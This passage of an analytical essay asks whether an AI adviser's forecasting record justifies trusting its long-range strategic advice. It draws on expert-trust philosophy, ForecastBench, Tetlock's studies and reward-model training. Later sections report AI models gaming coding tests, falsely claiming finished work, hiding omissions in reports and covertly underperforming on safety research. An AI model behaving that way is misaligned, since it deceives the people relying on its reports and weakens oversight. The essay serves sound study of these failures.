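Kitcher's version requires only that the method works up to the boundary and that nobody has a good reason to think the boundary matters. Magnus sees no reason why a sceptic should not also demand a positive reason to expect success on the other side. He thinks this reason is easy to give for a telescope or microscope, at least provisionally, because the same physical object is used in the same way on both sides. He doubts that anyone can give one for scientific theories in general. Successful theories are not all made of the same stuff, so the success of some does not guarantee the truth of others.

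The minister could copy Galileo's method of working outwards by asking about next month, then next quarter, next year and three years from now, and watching for the point at which accuracy drops. This is a sensible way to deal with outcomes that come late, because distance in time increases gradually, like the faintness of stars. It helps much less with recommendations. The minister would be asking only what will happen, but also needs to know what would have happened without the reactors and how much money a given gain in safety is worth.

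An AI adviser also differs from a telescope in two ways. The minister's forty answers may have come from different models, because the company may have replaced the model several times while the minister was collecting them. Even if the model stayed the same, it could answer differently when a question's wording suggests that someone will score the answer, whereas a lens bends light in the same way whether or not anyone can check the view.

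People also have only a limited understanding of how these AI systems work. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past accuracy alone cannot justify belief in the reliability of deep learning models, which include today's chatbots. Training can produce many models that do equally well on test data but may behave very differently in use. Rare, extreme events make the problem worse, because a test set may contain few of them. Scientists usually can't see which patterns a model relies on, so they can't discard the bad ones.

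Duede writes about models that scientists use for prediction and classification. He has no doubt that relying on them can be justified, but he argues that the justification must come from something other than a good score. He thinks that neither trust in instruments nor trust in human experts provides a ready pattern for it. His equally accurate models closely resemble the adviser with broad skill and the adviser with local skill, whom the minister could not tell apart using forty questions.

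### What a novice can learn from an expert's record

Ministers faced this problem with human experts long before AI. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another when they disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals such as formal credentials, signs of bias, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

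Goldman argues that novices who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given can sometimes check it later. In 2000, for example, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on the day will be able to tell. Novices who repeatedly see an expert's forecasts come true can infer that the expert has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is. They can draw the same inference from successful repairs, since a car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can still tell that it runs after the mechanic has worked on it.

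Goldman adds that many such successes are too specific to be luck. When engineers first worked out how to land a spacecraft on the moon, they had countless sequences of steps to choose from, and almost all of them would have failed. Each of the minister's yes-or-no questions provides weaker evidence, so it takes forty of them to rule out guessing.

No adult who heard the eclipse forecast in 2000 is likely to be alive to check it in 2130, yet it deserves far more trust than most forecasts of next month's electricity price. Astronomers use the same laws of motion for that eclipse as for next year's, and they can estimate how fast the errors grow. These laws support premise 2 in this case, so success on near eclipses is a reason to trust forecasts of distant ones. A record can therefore be useful even over a long time horizon, but energy policy has no theory comparable to the laws of motion.

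Goldman says that a record shows expertise only within a domain. A car owner who has learned to trust a mechanic with repairs has no reason to ask the same mechanic whether the city should build a metro. He also says that a person's good record can be a reason to trust the people they have trained. An AI company might make a similar claim about the next version of its model, but a new version can have weaknesses the old one lacked.

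When no record covers a question, the minister might turn to another of Goldman's kinds of evidence, most obviously a second opinion. Goldman shows mathematically that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would be equally likely to agree whether the first was right or wrong. Suppose the odds start even, and two advisers each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. Their agreement raises the chance that they are right to about 84%, but if the second only repeats the first, it stays at 70%. Two chatbots that learned from much of the same text may be closer to the second case.

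Outsiders can often find evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A minister can ask who built the adviser and whether that company would gain from a reactor programme, but finding no sign that it would does not show that the advice is sound.

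Goldman ends by calling the outlook "decidedly mixed". Novices can sometimes verify records, but often they can't. A juror listening to two expert witnesses, for example, has no chance to look up how often each has been right.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A minister who trusts the adviser still has to decide how much weight to give his own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that people who learn what a human authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all their own earlier reasons on the question, according to *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), which criticises her view.

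*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the same thesis for AI systems and calls it AI preemptionism. The main argument for it is about track records. If a system reliably outperforms its user in some domain, adopting its answer will be more accurate on average than any compromise between that answer and the user's own.

The argument is strong for the minister's monthly questions. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time, the minister is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right about 86% of the time, so the minister should always follow the adviser's advice. The minister's own opinion is still useful for judging how confident to be, because when the two agree, they are right about 93% of the time.

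The adviser's expected accuracy on reactors is only 70%, so the minister's other sources can change the decision. If the minister's officials are right 75% of the time on such questions and they disagree with the adviser, the adviser is right only about 44% of the time. A minister who relied on the adviser alone would choose wrongly more often than one who weighed both.

Lange rejects preemptionism, mainly for other reasons. An AI system may have overlooked something the user knows, and its general success can lead people to assume that it has already taken everything into account. People may also get stuck in an information environment shaped by AI, with no clear signs that anything is wrong. And if a doctor sets aside medical reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis, the doctor's only basis for believing it is the machine.

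Some of these complaints apply more to an image classifier than to a current chatbot, which will give reasons at length and admit doubt if asked. But seeing reasons may make people defer more, as the full title of *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests.

Lange instead proposes a "total evidence" view, on which users add the AI's output to their own reasons rather than replacing those reasons with it. He still recommends deferring to a system with proven superiority unless the question lies outside its validated domain, it shows signs of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. On routine questions, his rule will therefore often lead to the same action as preemptionism. He thinks that few current AI systems easily qualify for such deference, though some narrow ones can come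 close. Examples include medical imaging tools that have passed rigorous clinical validation and work within a well-defined domain, and specialised systems in finance and engineering that undergo continuous audits and work under expert oversight.

The condition about domains matters most for the minister, but preemptionists need it too, since their thesis also covers only the domain in which the AI is an authority. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* treats a calculator as a legitimate authority because people understand well enough what it can and cannot do. Nobody would ask a calculator whether to build a reactor, but a chatbot will answer that question in the same confident prose it uses for checkable ones. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "misinformed deference" for cases where misleading signs of reliability make unwarranted trust look justified.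 It discusses signals that the system itself gives, but an accurate record can mislead in the same way if the minister applies it to the wrong questions.

Neither Lange nor the preemptionists explain how to tell where a domain ends. If the adviser's domain is energy policy, its 36 correct answers partly validate it, and the minister should give its advice on reactors considerable weight. If the domain is monthly energy statistics, the reactor question lies outside it and the default no longer applies. The forty answers fit both descriptions equally well, so the minister needs other evidence to choose between them.

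## How accuracy changes as questions reach further ahead

If advisers who forecast well over a month usually also forecast well over twenty years, the minister should give the 36 correct answers considerable weight in the reactor decision. Researchers have followed a few human forecasters for up to 25 years to test this. AI models have not been good forecasters for long enough for anyone to test them the same way, so the evidence on AI comes mostly from questions whose answers were known within months.

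### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test of how accurately AI models forecast real events. Every two weeks, the organisers publish 1,000 new questions that nobody can yet answer, so no model can have learned the answers in training (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024).

A computer program generates the *dataset questions* from regularly updated statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. *Market questions* come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites.

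For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years. This is close to the experiment the minister needs, because the same forecaster answers the same question at increasing distances, but it takes ten years to complete. The human forecasters gave their answers in July 2024, so their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. Karger and colleagues published scores only for horizons up to 180 days, and they designed the leaderboard to sort results by question type, not by horizon. In February 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted that the longer-range questions, which call for more judgment, were still pending.

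For comparison, 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), and the public's had a score of 0.121. In 2024, the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well as the public, with a score of 0.122.

### Parity with the best human forecasters

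The models then improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) recounts a 2025 disagreement between the forecaster Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) put the remaining gap at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress.

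The accuracy gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed in about six months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgment because many concern unusual, one-off events.

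Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, disputed the claim in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the institute had compared steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. Teams of superforecasters do better than individuals. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were not ones decision-makers need answered. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a rival AI system, contains a similar complaint about questions on chess players' ratings.

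The institute had already acknowledged that the human forecasts were old and promised a new round for autumn 2026. Its comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, because the people and the newer models answered different questions.

For the minister, Good Judgment's most important objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the price of each market question from ten days before their forecast is due. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment quotes the benchmark's own managers, who found that GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market price for 26 of 122 questions.

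*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how well a forecaster would score by just submitting the price it had seen. It uses the Brier Index, a version of the Brier score on which higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50 points.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
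| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters with enough answered questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters did better, but one would expect about two of the 527 to look that good by luck. Dominus still takes these two results seriously, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 questions.

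If an AI adviser had earned its record by copying markets, that would matter to the minister, because no market sets a price on whether a reactor programme will prove wise. The adviser would have nothing to copy on that question, so its skill would clearly be local.

There is good evidence that the best systems do more than copy the market price. The models that scored 51.5 without the price also lacked access to the news, which the leading systems have. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The forecasting company FutureSearch also bets on questions where its AI disagrees with the market, and its $100,000 portfolio had grown by 6% since June. The same article describes a developer at another firm, Preseen, who turned $35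 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this is weak evidence because most failures go unreported.

Wilson (2026) reports the newest comparison with people in Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

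AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The record of how far ahead people can forecast is longer than the record for AI systems.

### Twenty-five years of human forecasts

Good evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, a proper experiment on forecasts of ten years or more takes at least ten years. Both sides of the argument have mostly relied on anecdotes, with optimists choosing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists choosing famous failures.

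Within a year, more skilled forecasters seem able to predict events further ahead. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The main source on longer horizons is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored specialists' forecasts over one to five years. The specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and accuracy fell as the questions reached further ahead. They still did better than guessing, contrary to a popular summary that compares them to dart-throwing chimpanzees.

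Tetlock had also asked some forecasters about the next 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored those answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, after the last of them came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether various borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

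Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, since borders and nuclear status change slowly. They compared specialists on each subject with the other forecasters and with two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other gives every country the average frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows Brier scores, so lower is better:

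| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average-frequency rule | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

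All the scores are low because most countries on the lists did not change, so the comparison between columns is what matters.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists kept a clear lead for 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power in that time and 9% to cases where it didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the specialists had no advantage at any horizon, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast. By 25 years, both groups were only slightly better than the average-frequency rule.

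These results give the minister some support, because on the subject where specialists outperformed other people over five years, they also did so over 25. But a minister who compared each group with the simple rules at five years to decide which to trust for the next twenty could easily have chosen wrongly. By then, the border forecasters had comfortably beaten both rules, while the nuclear specialists had only equalled them because so little had happened. The nuclear specialists' large advantage over the rules appeared only at ten years.

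The evidence is also thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers during the study, so the specialists' success depends heavily on three countries. The study included only 15 specialists on nuclear weapons, who spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues say the study's main value is to prompt better studies.

### Errors that grow with distance

Part of the difficulty of long-range forecasting is arithmetic. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in *T* years is

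P = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 2% yearly chance that some future government cancels the reactor programme compounds to a 33% chance over twenty years. People tend to underestimate how quickly such risks add up. Most of the forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years gave it a lower chance over longer periods than compounding implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the compounded figures.

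An AI adviser can do this calculation without error, but it still has to get the 2% right. The formula also assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which is doubtful when governments change and costs rise.

A forecaster who dismisses rare disasters can look excellent for decades. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, where higher is worse. Nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

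The two groups gave almost the same probability of nuclear war in the next hundred years, 40% and 42%. Knowing which group had been more accurate over 25 years therefore couldn't help anyone choose between their longer-range forecasts.

Discussion does not reliably settle such questions either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-month debate between specialists and superforecasters about threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run danger from AI. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's mind much.

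### When experience produces skill

Expertise helped with questions about nuclear weapons but not with questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think this is most likely because the engineering needed to build a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the politics of breaking up a country does not.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a related conclusion about intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for documenting errors in expert judgment, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that people can trust an expert's intuition if the environment is regular enough for present signs to indicate what will happen, and if the expert has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice and clear, prompt feedback.

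A firefighter attends many fires and sees within minutes whether a floor collapses. Kahneman and Klein thought that long-range political forecasting failed the first condition almost completely. The results on nuclear weapons suggest that they were too pessimistic about some subjects, although the nuclear specialists could also reason from their knowledge of engineering and didn't have to rely on intuition.

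Kahneman and Klein also warned that people who are skilled at one task often make judgments on a related task where they have no skill. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will do well but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Outsiders, and often the analyst, see these as the same task.

Monthly energy questions meet both conditions fairly well, because demand follows the seasons and the outcome is known every month. Reactor programmes have some regularities, such as a tendency to run over budget, but a person sees few of them completed in a career.

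AI forecasters can get far more practice than people can. Their developers give them snapshots of old data, ask about events that have since happened, and rerun the same questions after changing the system. People can't repeat questions this way because they can't forget the outcome before trying again. But this method needs many questions with known answers, and there are far fewer completed twenty-year energy programmes than monthly gas figures.

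### What strategy requires beyond forecasting

An adviser who knew exactly what electricity demand would be in 2046 might still not know what the minister should do. Forecasters answer questions that somebody else has written, but a strategist also has to come up with the options, and the best one may not be on the minister's list. Perhaps the country should build two reactors and then decide about the rest, or spend the money on cables to its neighbours.

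ForecastBench does not measure this work, but AI systems may be able to do some of it. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, whose forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, says that the most advanced models can write questions about the future as well as answer them.

The minister then needs to know what each option would cause. An ordinary forecast gives the probability that electricity will be cheap in 2046. A conditional forecast gives one probability if the country builds the reactors and another if it doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog in November 2026 that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI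 was still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

An accurate conditional forecast can also lead to bad advice. Suppose rich countries with stable governments are more likely to commit to reactors, and tend to end up with cheap electricity whatever they build. An adviser could then correctly forecast that electricity is more likely to be cheap if the country commits, even if the reactors themselves make no difference to the price. The minister would be wrong to conclude from this forecast that committing would make electricity cheaper.

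Other people also respond to a strategy, whereas a forecast of gas storage doesn't change how much gas is stored. A reactor supplier that knows the country is committed can raise its price. An opposition party may promise to cancel the programme, which would frighten investors before any election. A good strategist has to anticipate these reactions and choose a plan that still works after them.

Finally, the choice depends on values, such as how much extra cost to accept for a given reduction in emissions or in dependence on foreign gas. Breaking the plan into smaller claims lets an adviser forecast some of the causes and reactions, but those forecasts don't settle how much the reductions are worth.

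### The same advice for every company

Tests of AI on strategy itself are much rarer than forecasting tournaments. The best-known recent test concerns business. Levina's *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* summarises a study that she and two colleagues published in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They coined "trendslop" for strategic advice that follows management fashion instead of reasoning about the case.

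The researchers gave seven AI models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, a series of business dilemmas, each with two possible answers (Rogelberg, 2026, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*). The dilemmas included whether a company should put long-term or short-term growth first, and whether it should use technology to replace workers or to help them do their jobs.

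Across thousands of simulations, the models almost always recommended the same fashionable options, such as helping workers rather than replacing them and putting the long term ahead of the short term. The researchers had expected the advice to vary if it was based on each company's circumstances. They think the models had learned the good and bad associations of management terms from their training text, where "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds outdated.

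Rewording the question or asking for a list of pros and cons often made little difference. Giving the models detailed descriptions of each company reduced the bias only modestly, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, so a lack of information was not the only problem. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing, which is little help to a company that can afford only one.

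The study measured how uniform the advice was, and uniform advice can be good. If helping workers is the better policy for nine companies in ten, an excellent consultant will recommend it nine times in ten. The small effect of added context is more worrying, because an adviser that hardly responds to a company's details will give the tenth company the wrong advice. Uniform advice is also less useful against competitors, since a company gains little from a clever market position if its rivals asked the same model and got the same idea.

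GPT-5, which was tested in this study, was also one of the two models in the Cassi system that tied for second place on ForecastBench in January 2026, behind only the superforecasters. Cassi had added news searches and several rounds of checking, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a model that could support some of the best short-range forecasts also gave companies much the same strategic advice whatever their circumstances. To find out whether that advice was bad, researchers would have to follow companies that took it and similar companies that did not, probably for years.

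## How AI training treats tasks that no one can score

The way developers train AI models may help to explain why a model can support excellent forecasts and still give every company much the same strategic advice. Developers can score a forecast or a piece of mathematics against the right answer. They have no right answer for advice about a reactor programme, so they must rely on somebody's opinion of it. A model trained in both ways could learn to give accurate answers about gas storage but advice about reactors that only sounds right, even if nobody intended the difference.

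### Reward for correctness and reward for approval

A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, a grader gives it a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After many thousands of repetitions, the model is better at whatever the grader rewards.

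When a question has a known answer, a simple program can grade responses, giving 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Mathematical proof is the ideal case. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so the grader rewards exactly what people want. Forecasting questions based on old data are nearly as good.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that ethical deliberation has no answer key. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) puts diplomacy and moral philosophy in the same group, along with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. For open-ended tasks, companies commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a second AI model, the reward model, to predict those preferences and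 grade the first model's answers.

Under this second method, the average reward depends on how often reviewers approve of an answer:

P(approved) = P(right) × P(approved | right) + P(wrong) × P(approved | wrong)

Suppose an adviser's strategic recommendations are right 60% of the time, and reviewers approve 80% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. The adviser could raise its approval rate by becoming right 70% of the time, or by writing more persuasively, which would raise approval of both right and wrong recommendations by 10 percentage points.

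| Grader | Average reward at the start | After becoming more accurate | After becoming more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares answers with the facts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Asks reviewers for approval | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

A grader with access to the facts rewards only accuracy, but reviewers reward persuasiveness ten times as much as accuracy because they can barely tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Even the best energy economists in the country may not know which reactor programmes will look wise in twenty years.

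OpenAI trained its GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began flattering users so much that the company had to withdraw an update, according to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a blog post sharply critical of the company.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the effect by comparing models before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked became substantially more common. The increases were smaller on a second benchmark, about political neutrality: 9.8% for weasel words, 6.1% for empty rhetoric, and about 4% each for unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements).

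The problem remains when AI reviewers replace the human ones. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that standard AI judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose, so a model trained on their judgments would learn to write worse.

### Which errors survive training

Training on reviewers' approval can still make an AI adviser much better, because reviewers catch many mistakes. But it doesn't remove the mistakes they miss.

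Suppose a batch of strategy papers contains 100 errors. Eighty are obvious, such as sums that don't add up, and the other 20 are subtle, such as an unstated assumption that no future government will cancel the reactors. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in all. If training eliminates the errors they caught, the next batch contains 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, and the reviewers catch 9 of those 26. After another round of training, 17 errors remain, nearly all of them subtle, and the reviewers catch about two.

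The adviser's errors have fallen from 100 to 17. But reviewers who remember catching three-quarters of the errors at the start, and assume they still do, would conclude from their two catches that the papers contained about three errors. Their confidence in the advice has therefore grown faster than its quality.

### The AI Security Institute's argument

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this effect part of a larger argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). The paper discusses a plan to have AI models do more and more of the research on making their successors safe. The research would end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is not to be secretly pursuing its own aims.

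Such an assessment is much like advice on a reactor programme. Developers can't safely find out whether a powerful model is dangerous by releasing it and watching, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how far to trust it. They may learn that the assessment was too optimistic only after they have released the model.

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they used, and a minister can tell whether a letter is polite. Twenty-year energy plans are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because nobody can recognize a good one in the same way.

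Human scientists also make errors of judgment that whole fields fail to notice. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 eventually led them to abandon the idea. Physics could recover because physicists kept testing their ideas and being wrong in the meantime did little harm. A government halfway through building ten reactors is much less able to test its strategy and recover from a mistake.

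The paper gives five reasons why errors may be harder to find in research done by AI than in research done by people. The most important is that training optimises AI work for human approval more strongly than human work is optimised for it, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. AI models also make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an AI running a secret test of another model might give the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose.

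The volume of AI research makes it harder to see how results depend on one another, and reviewers may have to hurry. Some future safety arguments may use concepts that no human can follow, so nobody could find the mistakes in them. Copies of a model also share the same training, so they tend to make the same errors.

Shared errors can make a conclusion unreliable even if each report behind it is sound by itself. Suppose the minister commissions ten AI reports on the reactor programme, and each is twice as likely to be favourable if the programme is wise as if it is not. Starting from even odds, ten independent favourable reports would make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the programme is wise. If all ten rest on the same assumption about interest rates and add no other evidence, the odds are only 2 to 1. A minister who doesn't know about the shared assumption will be far too confident, though no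 report contains a false statement.

This problem can arise without any intent to deceive, and Bowkis and colleagues deliberately leave sabotage aside. An AI adviser could be as honest as Schall, the Jesuit astronomer in Beijing, and still produce bad strategy that reviewers approve of, because neither the reviewers nor the training process could distinguish good strategy from bad.

The paper makes an argument and does not measure how many errors reviewers miss. Its figures on current behaviour come from tasks where the failures were easy to see. When asked to complete impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models can pursue the appearance of success, but they include only failures that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept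 that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as people give AI harder work.

### Work that looks finished

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar pattern in his own use of AI. He writes that models often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He saw this mostly on large or difficult tasks, on work other than ordinary programming, and on tasks whose results a program couldn't easily check.

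In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a piece of software to a different way of running its tasks and to test the changes. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the software using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the model described leaving the old functions in place as a deliberate "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had really made the conversion, it said it had not.

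Work with no mechanical check at all, such as conceptual writing, was worse in a different way, because the models seemed to him to be barely trying. He also almost never saw an unprompted warning from a model that it might have done a job badly, so a minister can't take the lack of such warnings in a strategy paper as a sign that it is sound.

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how hard-to-check tasks are graded during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices failed attempts but not missing ones, a model gets a higher reward by skipping the difficult part and not mentioning it than by trying and failing. He attributes the behaviour mostly to a collection of habits that earned rewards in training, and doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan.

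Greenblatt's account is based on his own experience as an expert user, informed by conversations with others. He did not run a controlled experiment or count failures over a fixed set of tasks. Most of his experience was with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. This is an unusual way to use them, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see these failures much less often.

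Another difficulty with his explanation is that tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, so some of the poor work may come from a lack of skill. Greenblatt admits that he often couldn't tell whether it did. The model's answer about the software conversion is better evidence for his view, because the model could recognise the omission as soon as he asked but had not reported it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the same kind of behaviour in the company's own models, and gives pretending to have completed a task as an example of the most common failures.

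Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. Companies have a strong commercial reason to fix failures that their customers notice. In November 2026, according to an OpenAI safety report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's newest models were still more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

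### How much people can still check

An employee of an AI company who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" wrote the most detailed reply to Greenblatt in the comments under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He accepted Greenblatt's observations and said they had persuaded him that the problem was more common than he had thought. But he considered it much less frightening than the failures many researchers had expected from models this capable, such as a persistent pursuit of power. In his view, the models follow learned habits and generally admit mistakes when asked directly, and their misbehavior is easier to detect and measure than a strategic deceiver's would be.

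Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the point about admitting mistakes. He was less reassured by the absence of worse behaviour, because he had never thought such behaviour likely at this level of ability.

The minister should certainly ask the adviser what it left out, which is an easy and useful check. But the question can only reveal faults the model is able to recognise. The model in Greenblatt's example could detect that it had not converted the software. If an adviser wrongly assumes interest rates will stay low, the error is not an omission it could report. The employee was quite worried that developers would fail to make AI good at hard-to-evaluate tasks, such as advising people during a period of extremely fast AI progress.

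Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a more general defence of current models in late 2025. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that people can still understand what models do by reviewing it directly. A record of a model's work may be so long that reviewers need AI help to read it, but humans can understand every part of it. When reviewers can establish what went wrong, developers can correct the training and try again.

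That is a good reason to doubt that most AI work is already full of undetected errors, but it applies less well to strategy. A reviewer can follow every sentence of a reactor plan, confirm every figure, and still not know whether the plan is wise. Hubinger also expects direct review to stop working as models become more capable than the people overseeing them, and models have improved a lot since he wrote. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

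### Can checkable training improve uncheckable work?

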